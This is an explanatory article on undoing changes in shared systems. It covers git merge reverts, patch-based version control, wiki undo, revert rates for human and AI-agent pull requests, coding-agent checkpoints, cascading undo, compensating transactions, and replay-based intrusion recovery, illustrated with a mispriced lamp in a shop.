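In *How to revert a faulty merge* (2008), git's creator, Linus Torvalds, and its maintainer, Junio Hamano, replied to a user whose team had merged a branch, found that it broke something and reverted the merge. The developers then fixed the branch and the team merged it again, but the second merge brought in only the fixes, without the changes they were meant to fix.

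In the diagram, P and Q are the original commits on the branch, M is the merge, W is its revert and R is the fix.

```
mainline:  o---o---o---M---x---W---x
                \     /
branch:          P---Q-------R
```

This happens because git does a three-way merge, using the last commit that both lines share as the base. That commit is Q, because M made Q part of the main line's history and W did not change that. As Torvalds wrote of reverts, "it undoes the data, but no, it doesn't undo history". The base and the branch both contain the changes from P and Q, but the main line doesn't, since W removed them. For those changes, only the main line differs from the base, so git follows the main line and leaves them out. R exists only on the branch, so git adds it.

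If the developers added fixes on top of the old branch, the solution is to revert W, which brings P and Q back, and then merge. If they rebuilt the branch from scratch on the updated main line, a plain merge works, and reverting W first would cause many conflicts by restoring the old version of their work alongside the new one. Whoever merges therefore has to know how the developers repaired the branch.

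Torvalds advised against reverting merges where possible. Reverting a merge creates one large commit that reverses everything on the branch, which is of little help to a programmer who later searches the history for the change that caused a bug. It is better to find the faulty commit on the branch and fix or revert that one. Sometimes, though, the whole branch was not ready and the merge has to be reverted.

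### Patches instead of snapshots: Darcs and Pijul

Git stores states and computes changes by comparing them. Darcs, a version-control system from the early 2000s, and the newer Pijul instead store the changes, called patches, and treat a repository as a collection of them. Patches that commute can swap places, with line numbers adjusted where necessary, much as Prakash and Knister's Transpose function reorders operations.

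To remove a patch, Darcs moves it past the later patches to the end of the sequence and drops it. A later patch depends on an earlier one if Darcs can't reorder the two, for instance because the later patch edits a line that the earlier one added. The user has to remove any dependent patches as well. Darcs therefore shows the user which later patches are affected before the removal, whereas git shows only the conflicting lines.

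Dropping a patch leaves no equivalent of W, so someone can add the same patch again later without the trouble that follows a reverted merge. But as with git's reset, everyone else's copy still has the patch, and it comes back when they next share their work. Both systems can instead record an inverse patch, which is safer in a shared repository.

Neither system prevents the broken invoice. Bob's patch creates a new file and touches none of Ann's lines, so the two patches commute and the system lets a user remove Ann's. If Bob had instead corrected a typo in a comment that Ann wrote above her function, his patch would have depended on hers. Both systems determine dependencies from the text that patches change, so they can record a dependency for a harmless typo correction and miss one created by a call to the function.

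Git has the opposite weakness. Each commit points to its parent, so the history shows that Bob had Ann's commit when he wrote his, but it shows the same for every earlier commit in the project. The true dependencies are more than Darcs detects and fewer than git's history implies. Darcs lets the author of a patch name extra dependencies by hand, which would solve the problem if Bob thought of it at the time.

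Darcs does handle one kind of semantic dependency, because it has a patch type that replaces one word with another throughout a file. If Ann uses it to rename a function while Bob adds a call under the old name in the same file, merging the two patches renames Bob's call too. A call in a file that Ann's patch doesn't cover keeps the old name and fails.

### The undo link on a wiki page

MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, lets people selectively undo edits without knowing what a merge is. The undo link next to each edit in a page's history opens the editing form with that edit removed and later ones kept, and the user can check the text before saving it. MediaWiki produces this text with a three-way merge like git's, using the version created by the unwanted edit as the base.

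If later edits overlap with the unwanted one, MediaWiki reports that it can't undo the edit because of conflicting edits in between, and the user has to make the change by hand. This happens more often than one might expect, because the merge compares whole lines and a paragraph on a wiki page is usually one long line, so two people who edit different sentences of the same paragraph change the same line. Unlike git, MediaWiki doesn't mark the conflicting passage for the user to resolve.

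The preview shows the user the result every time, even when the merge is clean. The user may then notice that the sentence after the removed claim no longer makes sense, but is less likely to notice a mismatch further down the page or on another page that repeated the claim.

### How often programmers revert commits

Git's automatic message for a revert contains the words "This reverts commit" and the identifier of the reverted commit, so researchers can find reverts by searching the messages. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* did this for the Linux kernel and compared patches that developers wrote entirely by hand, patches they wrote in response to a bug-finding tool, and patches that a tool generated from a standard pattern. Developers later reverted 2.81% of the hand-written patches, 0.27% of those that followed a tool's warning and 0.32% of the generated ones. The median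 delay before a revert was 60, 250 and 20 days respectively.

*Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) gives a low estimate because it counts only explicit reverts. A kernel developer who wants to revert a patch that has reached the main line must submit a new patch explaining why, so developers presumably do it only for good reason. The delays matter more for selective undo than the percentages, because two months of kernel development usually add thousands of commits, any of which may rely on the one being reverted.

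Git's manual strongly recommends explaining the reason for a revert in the commit message, but many people don't. *ReDef* (2025) collected reverts to build a dataset of faulty code changes, and sorted the reverted commits into failed fixes, newly introduced bugs and everything else. After filtering, 3,164 of 6,257 candidates remained. Most of the others were dropped because the message did not state the reason clearly enough.

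*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests by people and AI agents in public GitHub projects for 90 days. It found signs of a revert after 11.5% of the pull requests by people. The figures for the agents follow.

| Author of the pull request | Merged pull requests | Followed by a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
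| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |

Only the figures for Devin and Codex differ reliably from the human one. Users chose which tasks to give to which agent, so the results don't show that Codex wrote code twice as good as people did. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so today's agents may do better or worse.

The measurement is also rough. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and counted any later commit to it whose message looked like a revert, though that commit may have reverted somebody else's work. This probably helps explain why the human rate is four times the kernel's, and it makes the absolute numbers a poor guide to how often people undo a given change. The method also misses anyone who removed the code without calling it a revert.

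People may also repair an agent's code instead of reverting it. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which later commits changed agents' code less often than people's code, but more often to correct it. The paper also cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. If nobody has read the code closely, perhaps nobody remembers what relies on it.

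None of these studies measured how often a revert needed manual repair. The commit message usually looks the same whether git produced the revert alone or a programmer resolved conflicts by hand. Researchers could measure this by rerunning each revert automatically and comparing the result with what the programmer committed.

The closest figure to a conflict rate for reverts comes from *AgenticFlict* (2026), which simulated the merges of more than 107,000 pull requests by AI agents and found merge conflicts in 27.67%. This rate doesn't apply directly to reverts, which are a different kind of merge. The simulation also included no human pull requests for comparison and did not test for semantic conflicts.

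### Checkpoints in coding agents

Coding agents often have their own undo that works without commits. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session. By default it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one. With the rewind command, the user picks an earlier prompt and restores the files, the conversation or both.

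Restoring only the conversation or only the files can leave the two inconsistent. If the user rewinds the conversation but keeps the files, the agent continues without the part of the conversation in which it changed them.

A rewind undoes the edits an agent made with its file-editing tools, but agents also change files in other ways, and others are usually working at the same time.

| Change since the checkpoint | After the user rewinds the files |
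|---|---|
| Edit with Claude Code's own editing tools | Undone |
| Change by a shell command that Claude Code ran | Stays |
| Edit by a subagent, a helper that Claude Code starts for part of a task | Usually stays |
| Edit by a person or another session, in a file this session has not edited | Stays |
| Edit by a person or another session, in a file this session has also edited | May be undone |
| Edit to a file that is a symbolic or hard link | Stays, and Claude Code warns that it skipped the file |

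The fifth row is the case that puts a colleague's work at risk. Anthropic explains that checkpoints normally don't capture outside edits, "unless they happen to modify the same files as the current session". If Claude Code changes a file, Bob then corrects something else in it, and Ann rewinds, restoring the saved file would presumably remove Bob's correction too. Waghmare and Sufi's tests of restored copies had the same result.

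The rows where changes stay describe behavior that is safer for other people but can leave the project inconsistent. Suppose the agent edits a configuration file with its editing tool and then runs a command that generates code from it. A rewind restores the old configuration but keeps the generated code, which leaves the project in a state it was never in before. If the agent had also committed its work and pushed it to the shared repository, the rewind would not undo that commit either, and Ann would need to use git revert.

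Rewinding is also a form of linear undo. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* page, for developers building agents with its toolkit, gives the example of an agent that restructures a file and then adds tests. The user can undo only the tests, but undoing only the restructuring would take selective undo.

Anthropic presents checkpoints as quick recovery within a session and recommends git for permanent history and collaboration. However, git revert requires a working directory without uncommitted changes, according to Git's manual. If another agent is halfway through an edit in the same directory, Ann has to wait or do the revert somewhere else. Asthana's addition to git avoids this by creating the revert directly in the repository, without touching anyone's working files.

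## When later work depends on the change: undoing it too, or compensating

A clean revert can leave behind code that no longer works. In an organization, the work left behind may be orders, invoices and deliveries, which the people involved may want to keep.

Suppose a shop sells a lamp for €100, and one morning Ann types 80 into the price field by mistake. By noon, forty customers have each ordered one. The shop's software has reserved forty of the fifty lamps in stock and sent forty invoices for €80 each, a total of €3,200 instead of €4,000. Bob, who does the purchasing, has seen that only ten lamps are left and ordered forty more from the supplier at €70 each, for €2,800.

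Ann notices her mistake and sets the price back to 100. Nobody else has edited the field, so a group editor or git would find no conflict with this undo. But the invoices still come to €3,200, the lamps are still reserved, and the supplier is still preparing a delivery.

### Undoing the dependent work as well

Cascading undo reverses an operation and every later operation that depends on it. To do this, a program needs a dependency graph, in which each operation is a point with arrows to the operations that directly depend on it. In the shop, arrows lead from the price change to the forty orders, from each order to its invoice and its reservation, and from the reservations to Bob's purchase.

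The program starts with the price change and keeps adding operations that directly depend on something already in the set. The final set is called the transitive closure:

1. The price change alone makes 1 operation.
2. Adding the forty orders makes 41.
3. Adding the forty invoices and forty reservations makes 121.
4. Adding Bob's purchase makes 122.

It then works backwards, undoing the purchase, then the invoices and reservations, then the orders, and finally the price. This way, nothing disappears while something else still refers to it, such as an order with an open invoice.

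If the shop is open while it works backwards, though, the price stays at 80 until the last step. New customers can keep ordering at 80, and every new order adds to the closure. The shop therefore has to begin by either stopping sales of the lamp or restoring its price. Restoring the price first is safe because each order keeps its own copy of the price.

O'Brien and Shapiro's *Undo for anyone, anywhere, anytime* describes Joyce, an undo service for a user's whole computer that computes the closure in this way. Each application sends Joyce its actions along with constraints, for example that one action caused another. In the paper's example, a spreadsheet has logged actions A, B and C, where A caused C, and a document has logged x, y and z. Joyce cannot detect that z relies on A, so the user adds that constraint by hand. Undoing A then also removes C and z but keeps B, x and y.

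Joyce removes these actions either by running a compensating action for each, in reverse causal order, or by going back to a snapshot and rerunning everything else. The user sees the result and can accept or reject it. O'Brien and Shapiro built the text editor Babble on Joyce (*An Application Framework for Collaborative, Nomadic Applications*). When the user selects an insertion in Babble's history, Babble also highlights the text that depends on that insertion. A similar display for the shop would show Ann that correcting one number affects 121 other operations.

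Joyce refuses an undo in four situations, and the shop could run into all of them:

- Somebody has marked an action as impossible to undo. The example in *Undo for anyone, anywhere, anytime* is an action that prints and posts a cheque.
- One of the steps fails.
- The user lacks permission for one of the actions. Ann may be allowed to change prices but not to cancel Bob's purchase.
- The undo would also remove something that doesn't depend on the change. If a customer bought a lamp and a chair in a single transaction, cancelling the lamp would cancel the chair too.

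Each refusal applies to the whole undo, so one posted letter or one order that includes a chair would keep all 122 operations in place. The later version of Joyce described in *An Application Framework for Collaborative, Nomadic Applications* is less strict in the chair case, because it treats actions grouped with the undone one as dependent and removes them too.

In that version, an undo is a filter that hides an action and its dependants, including any that arrive later. Suppose a salesperson took an order at €80 on an offline tablet. Joyce would hide the order when the tablet reconnected. Git, by contrast, gave no warning when it accepted Carol's branch, which called a function Ann had already reverted. The filter works only on tentative actions. An action becomes permanent once the group's "primary", usually the person who created the document, commits it.

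### Removing too much and finding too little

Suppose 25 of the 40 customers would have bought the lamp at €100 anyway. Cascading undo cancels their orders with the rest, and the shop loses €2,500 of sales that it would have made without the mistake. The graph records that each order used the price, but not whether the price affected the customer's decision to buy. If a warehouse worker has noted on one of the reservations that the lamp is scratched, cascading undo deletes that note too.

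Cascading undo also throws away work that a small correction would save. Suppose the finance department has calculated the day's average order value from the forty lamp orders and sixty others worth €9,000. The total is €12,200, so the average is €122. The calculation used the wrong price, so cascading undo deletes it. A program that knows how averages work could instead take the lamp orders out:

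(100 × 122 − 3,200) / 60 = 150

The report then shows the right average for the other sixty orders, and nobody has to prepare it again. But this requires knowing what the report means, and a dependency graph records only that one thing used another.

The opposite failure is to miss dependent work. Carol saw the price list that morning and wrote "lamps from €80" in the shop's newsletter, and a salesperson quoted €80 to a hotel over the phone. Neither is in the graph. O'Brien and Shapiro acknowledge that "only the application and the user know what actually depends on what". Ann could draw an arrow from the price to the newsletter, but only if she knew about the newsletter.

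Software can infer some of these arrows. *Selective and Consistent Undoing of Model Changes* (Groher and Egyed, 2010) describes a tool that does this for software design diagrams, where a change in one diagram often affects others. The designer chooses what to undo, and the tool uses the consistency rules that the diagrams have to satisfy to suggest related changes to undo in the other diagrams. If the shop had a rule that every advertised price must match the price list, a similar tool could flag the newsletter, though not the phone call.

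Another approach is to record how each piece of work came about, known as its provenance. *Supporting Process Undo and Redo in Software Engineering Decision Making* (Zhao, Brun and Osterweil, 2013) proposes this so that a developer who finds a mistake in an early task can redo it without losing much of the later work.

If opening the price list counted as depending on it, the closure would include the newsletter, but also the work of everyone else who had looked at the list that morning. A system that automatically undoes the whole closure would then do more damage, while one that only shows the closure to a person would give them more entries to read.

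### Compensating steps

Compensation keeps the dependent work and adds new actions to make up for the damage. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, contrast it with rollback, which leaves no evidence of either the action or its reversal. When a bank returns a transfer, the account shows both the transfer and its return, and the bank may have charged a fee. If a package goes to the wrong address, the sender has to book a return and then a new delivery.

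Database designers adopted compensation partly to save time. A transaction that runs for hours can delay many short ones by keeping other users from the data it is using. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend what was done so far.

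If a saga has the steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ with compensations C₁, C₂ and C₃, and T₃ fails, the usual sequence is

T₁ T₂ C₂ C₁

Colombo and Pace use an online bookshop to explain the order in which compensations run. The shop takes the books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If no courier is available, the shop unpacks the books and refunds the customer, and only then raises the stock count and emails the customer. The count has to wait because the books can't be sold if the unpacking fails. If the charge fails, the right compensation depends on whether somebody has already packed the books. If a compensation fails, the system notifies a human operator.

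A lamp order could have these compensations:

| Step | Compensation while the lamp is in the shop | Compensation after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the lamp | Release it | Put it back in stock once it has returned |
| Send an invoice for €80 | Send a credit note for €80 | Refund €80 once the lamp has returned |
| Hand the lamp to a courier | Cancel the courier | Book and pay for a return |

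Sagas solve only part of the shop's problem, because they were meant for processes that fail midway, and none of the forty orders failed. In the life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the system discards the stored compensations once the whole transaction succeeds. Some of the models in their survey keep the compensations longer, and the shop would need one of those models to cancel a completed order at noon.

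A saga also doesn't connect the orders to Ann's mistake, because the compensations in the table belong to a single order and the price change isn't a step in any order. The shop still needs the dependency graph to find which orders used the wrong price before it can compensate for the mistake.

### When compensation gives the as-if-never result

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), Korth, Levy and Silberschatz argued that the usual database practice of hiding uncommitted work and treating commits as final doesn't suit long transactions. They wanted a way to undo even committed work without undoing everything that depends on it. Their model allows several kinds of correct compensation, from traditional undo to repairs specific to one application.

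Colombo and Pace describe the model's condition for a sound compensation. The transactions that depend on an operation should turn out the same whether it never happened or happened and was then compensated. If S is the state before the operation A, D is the dependent work and C is the compensation, the condition is

S·A·D·C = S·D

This is the as-if-never state again, except that the program reaches it by adding C at the end. The condition holds if C cancels A when it comes directly after it and C also commutes with D, because C can then change places with D:

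S·A·D·C = S·A·C·D = S·D

Suppose Ann had left the price alone but recorded ten lamps too many, so that the stock count was 60 instead of 50. Forty orders bring it down to 20, and subtracting 10 gives 10, the same as 50 minus 40, so the compensation is sound. But if there were only 35 lamps and the count showed 45, the software would accept all forty orders, and the correction would bring the count to −5. Without the mistake, the software would have refused the last five orders. Subtracting 10 no longer commutes with the orders, because whether the software accepts an order depends on the count.

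Restoring the price doesn't commute with the orders, because an order placed before the price is restored costs €80 and one placed afterwards costs €100. If D consists of forty orders, each for one lamp at the current price, the possible compensations compare as follows.

| History | Price | Total invoiced | Lamps reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty orders without the mistake | €100 | €4,000 | 40 |
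| Mistake, forty orders, price restored | €100 | €3,200 | 40 |
| The same, with all orders cancelled | €100 | €0 | 0 |
| The same, with a further €20 billed to each customer | €100 | €4,000 | 40 |

Only the last compensation satisfies the condition, and it is the one customers would object to most, because together they would owe €800 more than they had agreed to pay. The condition compares database states and doesn't take into account what customers agreed to.

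The condition also takes the forty orders as given. If only 25 customers would have ordered at €100, the invoices without the mistake would have come to €2,500, with 25 lamps reserved. The same ambiguity arose over whether Bob's line to the printer should say 8 May or 24 April. Here, though, the shop can write to all forty customers and ask whether they want to pay €100 or cancel. If they all answer as they would have decided that morning, 25 will pay. In practice some will refuse out of annoyance, and others may pay because they feel it is too late to look elsewhere.

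Colombo and Pace also describe a looser standard, by Caires and colleagues, under which compensation only has to restore a state equivalent to the original in some chosen sense. The shop could decide that an order with a credit note is equivalent to no order, since the customer owes nothing and the lamp is back on sale. A customer who turned down another shop's offer that morning would not see the two as equivalent. The looser standard is more realistic, but somebody has to choose what counts as equivalent, and the choice favours some people over others.

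### Who decides and who pays

The shop pays €70 for each lamp. If it accepts the forty orders at €80, it earns €10 on each, or €400. Without the mistake, fifteen of the customers wouldn't have bought a lamp at €100, so the shop would have earned €30 on each of 25 lamps, or €750. The mistake therefore costs €350, less than half the €800 undercharged on the invoices. Cancelling every order, as cascading undo would, earns nothing and annoys forty customers. Offering them the choice between paying €100 and cancelling earns more than accepting the orders if at least fourteen agree to pay, since 14 × €30 is €420.

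If Ann had typed 8 instead of 80, accepting the orders would lose €62 on each lamp, or €2,480 in all, and cancelling them would be much cheaper.

The size of the mistake also affects how strong the customers' claims are. A lamp reduced from €100 to €80 looks like an ordinary sale, so someone who ordered one had good reason to rely on the price and may already have given away an old lamp. Few people would believe that a €100 lamp costs €8. The University of Washington course slide *Compensating Transactions* lists cancelling a contract among the actions that have no complete compensation, and adds that contract law has many rules about which compensations are appropriate. A program can't work out from the dependency graph whether the forty customers can insist on their price, because that depends on the law that governs the sale and on whether the order or the invoice already made a contract.

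Bob and the supplier have relied on the mistake without knowing about it. If the shop accepts the orders, forty lamps will leave the warehouse and Bob was right to buy more. If it cancels them, it will have ninety lamps instead of the fifty it planned for. The shop therefore has to decide about the customers before the purchase, even though cascading undo would cancel the purchase first. If the supplier charges for cancelling the purchase, the shop should pay, since the supplier had no part in the mistake.

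According to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026), the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won after mistakenly distributing 620,000 bitcoins. Besides fairness, there is a practical reason for whoever made the mistake to pay. If customers and suppliers bore the costs of an undo, the shop would have little reason to count those costs when deciding whether to undo the mistake.

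Under Joyce's permission rule, Ann can't undo Bob's purchase unless she has the right to cancel purchases. That protects Bob, but Joyce refuses the whole undo if Ann lacks permission for any part of it, so a single dependent action by someone else can block it. It seems better to let Ann correct the price at once, to stop the damage from growing, and then let the people responsible for the orders, the purchase and the newsletter decide what to do about each.

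### Restoring the old state or repairing forward

Colombo and Pace distinguish compensation, which should return the system to its state before the failed activity, from reparation, which should leave it as if the activity had succeeded. For example, a bookshop that is missing some of the books in an order can repair the failure by sending the rest now and the missing ones later, without cancelling anything. Compensation suits processes in which a failure requires reversing earlier steps and each step has a clear counterpart. Reparation suits other processes, and many systems combine the two.

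For the lamps, repairing forward means treating the mistake as a sale that lasted one morning. The price goes back to €100, the forty invoices and Bob's purchase stand, and the accounts show a €20 discount on each invoice. Only the newsletter and the hotel's quote need a decision, and the shop can correct the newsletter if Carol hasn't sent it yet.

The main argument for repairing forward is that an undo is also a change that others will act on. Once the shop cancels forty orders, customers buy lamps elsewhere, and the shop can't get those sales back if it changes its mind. Accepting the orders affects the accounts and perhaps the newsletter, while cancelling them affects forty customers, the warehouse and the supplier.

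The main argument against keeping a wrong change because others have relied on it is that the more people build on the change, the harder it becomes to undo. If a shop always let its mistakes stand, someone who spotted a lamp mispriced at €8 could order thirty before anybody noticed, and the size of the order would become a reason not to cancel it. Reliance should count for less when the person knew about the mistake or hurried to profit from it. A history list shows when each order arrived and how large it was, which is some evidence of this but not proof.

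Timing matters too. At five past nine, with one order and no invoice, an apology and a cancellation cost almost nothing. Once the customer has the lamp, the shop would have to pay for a return, which could easily cost more than the €20 it would recover. If the mistake were €92, a return would probably still be worth paying for. The shop can make this comparison for each order, cancelling or repricing some and accepting others, although customers who find out may ask why they were treated differently.

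## Removing one change and rerunning the rest

The lamp shop could also reach the as-if-never state by restoring its data from just before Ann typed 80, leaving out her change and processing the morning's orders again at €100. The forty invoices would then total €4,000 and the day's average order would be €130, with no need for undo code specific to averages. This method, called replay, goes back to an earlier state and reruns the later operations without the unwanted one. Prakash and Knister's method moves later operations to new positions but keeps their content, whereas replay recalculates their results.

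Archer, Conway and Schneider gave this idea a precise form in *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (1984). In their model, a user's commands make up a script, and the document is whatever results from running the script. To undo C in the script A B C D E, the user strikes it out, and the system has to produce the document that A B D E would have produced. (Undo, skip and redo reaches the same state one command at a time.)

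The model gives every undo a definite result, but not always the one people want, because a command may have a different effect when it is rerun without the undone change. "Delete paragraph 4" removes the wrong paragraph if the undone command had inserted one above it. Or suppose Ann turns a square red, Bob deletes all red shapes, and Ann's change is then undone. The square survives the rerun, which is right if Bob objected to red and wrong if he wanted to remove the shapes he saw. Someone working alone would notice and correct the result. When many people's work is rerun, nobody checks each command, so the system has to record commands in a form that keeps their meaning.

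### Rewinding a mail server

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, applied replay to a mail server with many users. They had in mind mistakes by the server's operator, such as a badly configured spam filter that discards good mail for days. Restoring a backup would remove the bad configuration, but also all the mail that had arrived since. Their system works in three steps:

1. Rewind: the system restores all stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
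2. Repair: the operator fixes the problem and can change anything, even the mail software itself.
3. Replay: the system sends the recorded mail and user requests through the repaired server.

A proxy, a program between the users and the server, records each request before the server handles it. The log therefore contains the users' original requests, even if a faulty server then mishandled them, and it includes most mail that the server wrongly rejected. The operator can also remove individual requests from the log before the replay.

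Mail programs refer to messages by numbers that change as mail comes and goes, so replaying "delete message 7" could delete the wrong message, just as replaying "delete paragraph 4" could delete the wrong paragraph. The proxy gives every message a permanent identifier and looks up its current number during the replay.

Users will already have read some of the mail, and a message that somebody read on Tuesday may be gone after a replay with a corrected filter. The log keeps a short fingerprint of most of what each request showed the user, and the system compares it with what the same request returns in the replay. If a message or folder has disappeared or changed, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation. It doesn't leave a note about mail that newly appears, since recovering lost mail is the purpose of the repair.

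People also act on what they read. If a user read and deleted a message and the replay changes its text, the user might now want to keep it. The system cancels the deletion and tells the user, who can delete the message again. Brown and Patterson generally cancel only later requests that would destroy or overwrite something, which loses no data and limits what users have to clean up.

The system handles a failure differently once somebody has seen it. If a user tried to create a folder with an illegal name and then picked another name, the replay doesn't retry the first name, even if the repaired server would accept it. It also doesn't retry a delivery once the sender has received a final notice that the message bounced, because nobody knows what the sender did next. The system therefore holds back the final notice, typically for four hours, and tells the sender at once that delivery has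 failed but that it will keep trying. An operator who notices a mistake within that time can still get the mail delivered.

Brown and Patterson tested the system with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. It added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, and its log would have filled a 120 GB disk in about three weeks, not counting garbage that a bug wrote there. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage device could restore a snapshot in eight seconds, but only by deleting all later snapshots, so operators could not have reversed the undo.

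Replay was the weak point because it ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived. Replaying a week at that load would take more than five days, during which new mail would wait and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. Replay could be faster in practice, since real servers are quieter at night and Brown and Patterson blamed most of the delay on opening a new connection for every request. Even so, rerunning everything is too slow if nobody notices the mistake for a long time.

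### Removing an intruder's changes

After a break-in, everybody agrees that the attacker's changes should be removed and the legitimate users' work kept. Telling the two apart is hard because users may have run programs or read files that the attacker altered.

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, which logs the system calls on a computer. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system to read a file, start another program or use the network. Taser keeps the log on a second machine that the attacker can't easily reach. To start a recovery, the administrator points to a sign of the attack, such as a strange file. Taser traces the log back to possible sources, and the administrator picks the real one. Taser then works forward from that source to find the dependency closure, marking as affected any program that reads an affected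 file and any file that program then writes.

For each affected file, Taser starts from the last snapshot before the attack and repeats the legitimate writes that came before the first affected write. It repeats these writes from a record, without rerunning the programs that made them.

The full closure is far too large. In one test the attacker added an account to the password file, which every login reads, so every later login counted as part of the attack. Goel and colleagues had Taser ignore the file. This preserved the users' work, but under two of the three sets of rules Taser then missed the attacker's second login and two pictures the attacker had stored. Goel and colleagues advise running several sets of rules, from strict to lenient, and deciding by hand where the results differ. One day after each of six test incidents, no set of rules wrongly reverted more than 11 legitimate changes,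 whereas restoring a snapshot would have reverted between 633 and 1,877.

In another test, Taser lost other people's updates because it didn't rerun programs. An attacker broke into a server, came back six hours later and deleted records from a database that others kept updating. Taser restored the database to its state just before the deletion but couldn't recover the later updates, because the writes it had recorded were made to a database already missing the deleted records.

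In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) recreated the attack for their system, RETRO. RETRO restored the database to its state before the attack and reran a legitimate user's update script without human help.

RETRO can remove one change and rerun only the later actions it affected because its log contains what it needs to run a program again and to check whether the program's inputs have changed. Once the administrator names the attacker's action, RETRO replaces it with a harmless one, rolls back the files the attacker's action changed, and goes forward through every action that read or wrote those files. In this process, called selective re-execution, RETRO reruns an action only if its inputs have changed, then checks whatever used its results.

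Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file. The administrator then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. RETRO removes Eve's account as follows:

1. It restores the password file from before Eve's change.
2. The command that created Alice's account had read the file with Eve in it, so RETRO reruns the command. The file now contains Alice but not Eve.
3. Alice's login read the file too. RETRO reruns only the function that looked up her entry. It returns the same entry as before, so the rest of the login stands, along with everything Alice did afterward.

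Kim and colleagues tested this comparison on a real attack that changed the administrator's password. It cut the number of program runs that needed repair from 430 to 1.

Rerunning the remaining changes can give them different results. Linux identifies each user by a number, and the command that creates an account picks a free one. With Eve's account gone, rerunning that command would have given Alice a different number, and RETRO would have had to rerun her whole session. Kim and colleagues therefore made the rerun try Alice's original number first.

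RETRO needed no human help to recover from five of the ten attacks Kim and colleagues tested, judging by their detailed results, although they give the number as six in their summary. In three others, somebody only had to confirm that RETRO could ignore a login. For the remaining two, people had to redo work by hand or give it up. In one of them, the worst case, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so every later session had passed through it. RETRO can't rerun the users' own computers, and Kim and colleagues admit that asking an administrator to redo every session would be impractical. They suggest checking the affected files by hand instead.

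### Rerunning a website with its users

Taser and RETRO both need somebody to find the attack. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system that removes this requirement for websites. Given a security fix, Warp uses the repaired code to rerun every recorded page request that used the faulty code. If the result is the same, the request did not exploit the flaw and Warp does nothing more for it. If the result differs, Warp rolls back the database rows that the request changed, reruns the queries that depend on them, and reruns any page requests for which those queries now return different results.

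Warp logs page requests, database queries and their results, and the code files each request used. It also keeps every earlier version of each database row for as long as it keeps the log. A browser extension logs users' clicks and typing.

Warp needs the record from the browser because an attacker can act through another user. If an attacker hides a script in a wiki page that Alice opens, the script can edit other pages in her name, and the server can't distinguish those edits from her own. Warp opens the repaired page in a copy of the browser on the server and repeats what Alice clicked and typed. The script is gone, so only her own edits happen again. If the attacker had added text to a page before Alice edited it, Warp uses a three-way merge to apply her changes to the clean version.

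This fails if Alice's edit makes no sense without the attack, for instance because the attacker created the page. Warp then sets the conflict aside, continues the repair and prompts her about it when she next logs in. Chandra and colleagues tested six scenarios on MediaWiki with 100 users each. Four produced no conflicts, one produced conflicts for three users and one for a single user. In a separate test, the attacker overwrote entire pages, and all eight victims had conflicts.

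One of the six scenarios involved a mistake rather than an attack. An administrator gave a user too many rights and later cancelled that action, and Warp removed the edits the user had made with those rights. Ordinary users can also cancel their own past actions, but Warp abandons the attempt if it would cause a conflict for somebody else, unless the user is resolving a conflict that Warp reported to them. One dependent edit can therefore block the undo, as under Joyce's permission rule.

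Warp also keeps the website running during a repair. It builds the repaired version alongside the current one, carries over the changes that users make in the meantime, and pauses the site briefly to switch. During a repair, the wiki handled 24 to 30% fewer page visits than it normally did with Warp. RETRO, by contrast, requires the administrator to restart the computer before the repair begins.

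### What it costs

| | Taser | RETRO | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of speed in normal use | 0.6% when compiling the Linux kernel, 7.4% for a busy web server | 35% for a conference submission site, 89–127% in the most demanding tests | 24% for reading wiki pages, 27% for editing them |
| Log per day | 1.9 GB for a photo site, 8–11 GB under heavy load | 4 GB for the submission site, 100–150 GB in the most demanding tests | 2–3.2 GB at constant full load |
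| Repair time | About 5 minutes after one day, about an hour after a week | 0.3 seconds alone, 4.7 seconds with a kernel build in the log | 11–67 seconds if the attack affected few page visits, 27–29 minutes if it affected nearly all |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems by overhead. Taser's overhead is low partly because it doesn't record enough information to rerun programs. RETRO's overhead on the submission site falls to almost nothing if the computer has a spare processor core.

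Repair time depends mainly on how far the unwanted change has spread. RETRO's repair times come from a tiny attack, which added one line to a file that one legitimate program later changed, but the kernel build made the log 10,000 times larger and the repair only about 16 times slower. In Warp's tests with 5,000 users instead of 100, three of the attacks took 42 to 56 seconds to repair, although the server had needed about two and a half hours to do the original work.

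Selective re-execution helps least when the damage is widest. In the two scenarios where Warp had to rerun almost everything, the repair took about ten times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of this slowdown to their unoptimised prototype.

### Limits of a rerun

A rerun can't change what has already left the system. If an attacker's changes affected what a user saw in a terminal window, RETRO emails the user the difference between the old and new output. If a program would now send different data over the network, the administrator must choose whether to ignore the difference, send the new data, or deal with it manually. Warp can't undo the leak of private data or a password. If an attacker logs in with Alice's stolen password, fixing the flaw that exposed it doesn't undo what the attacker did in her name unless Alice identifies which browsers were hers.

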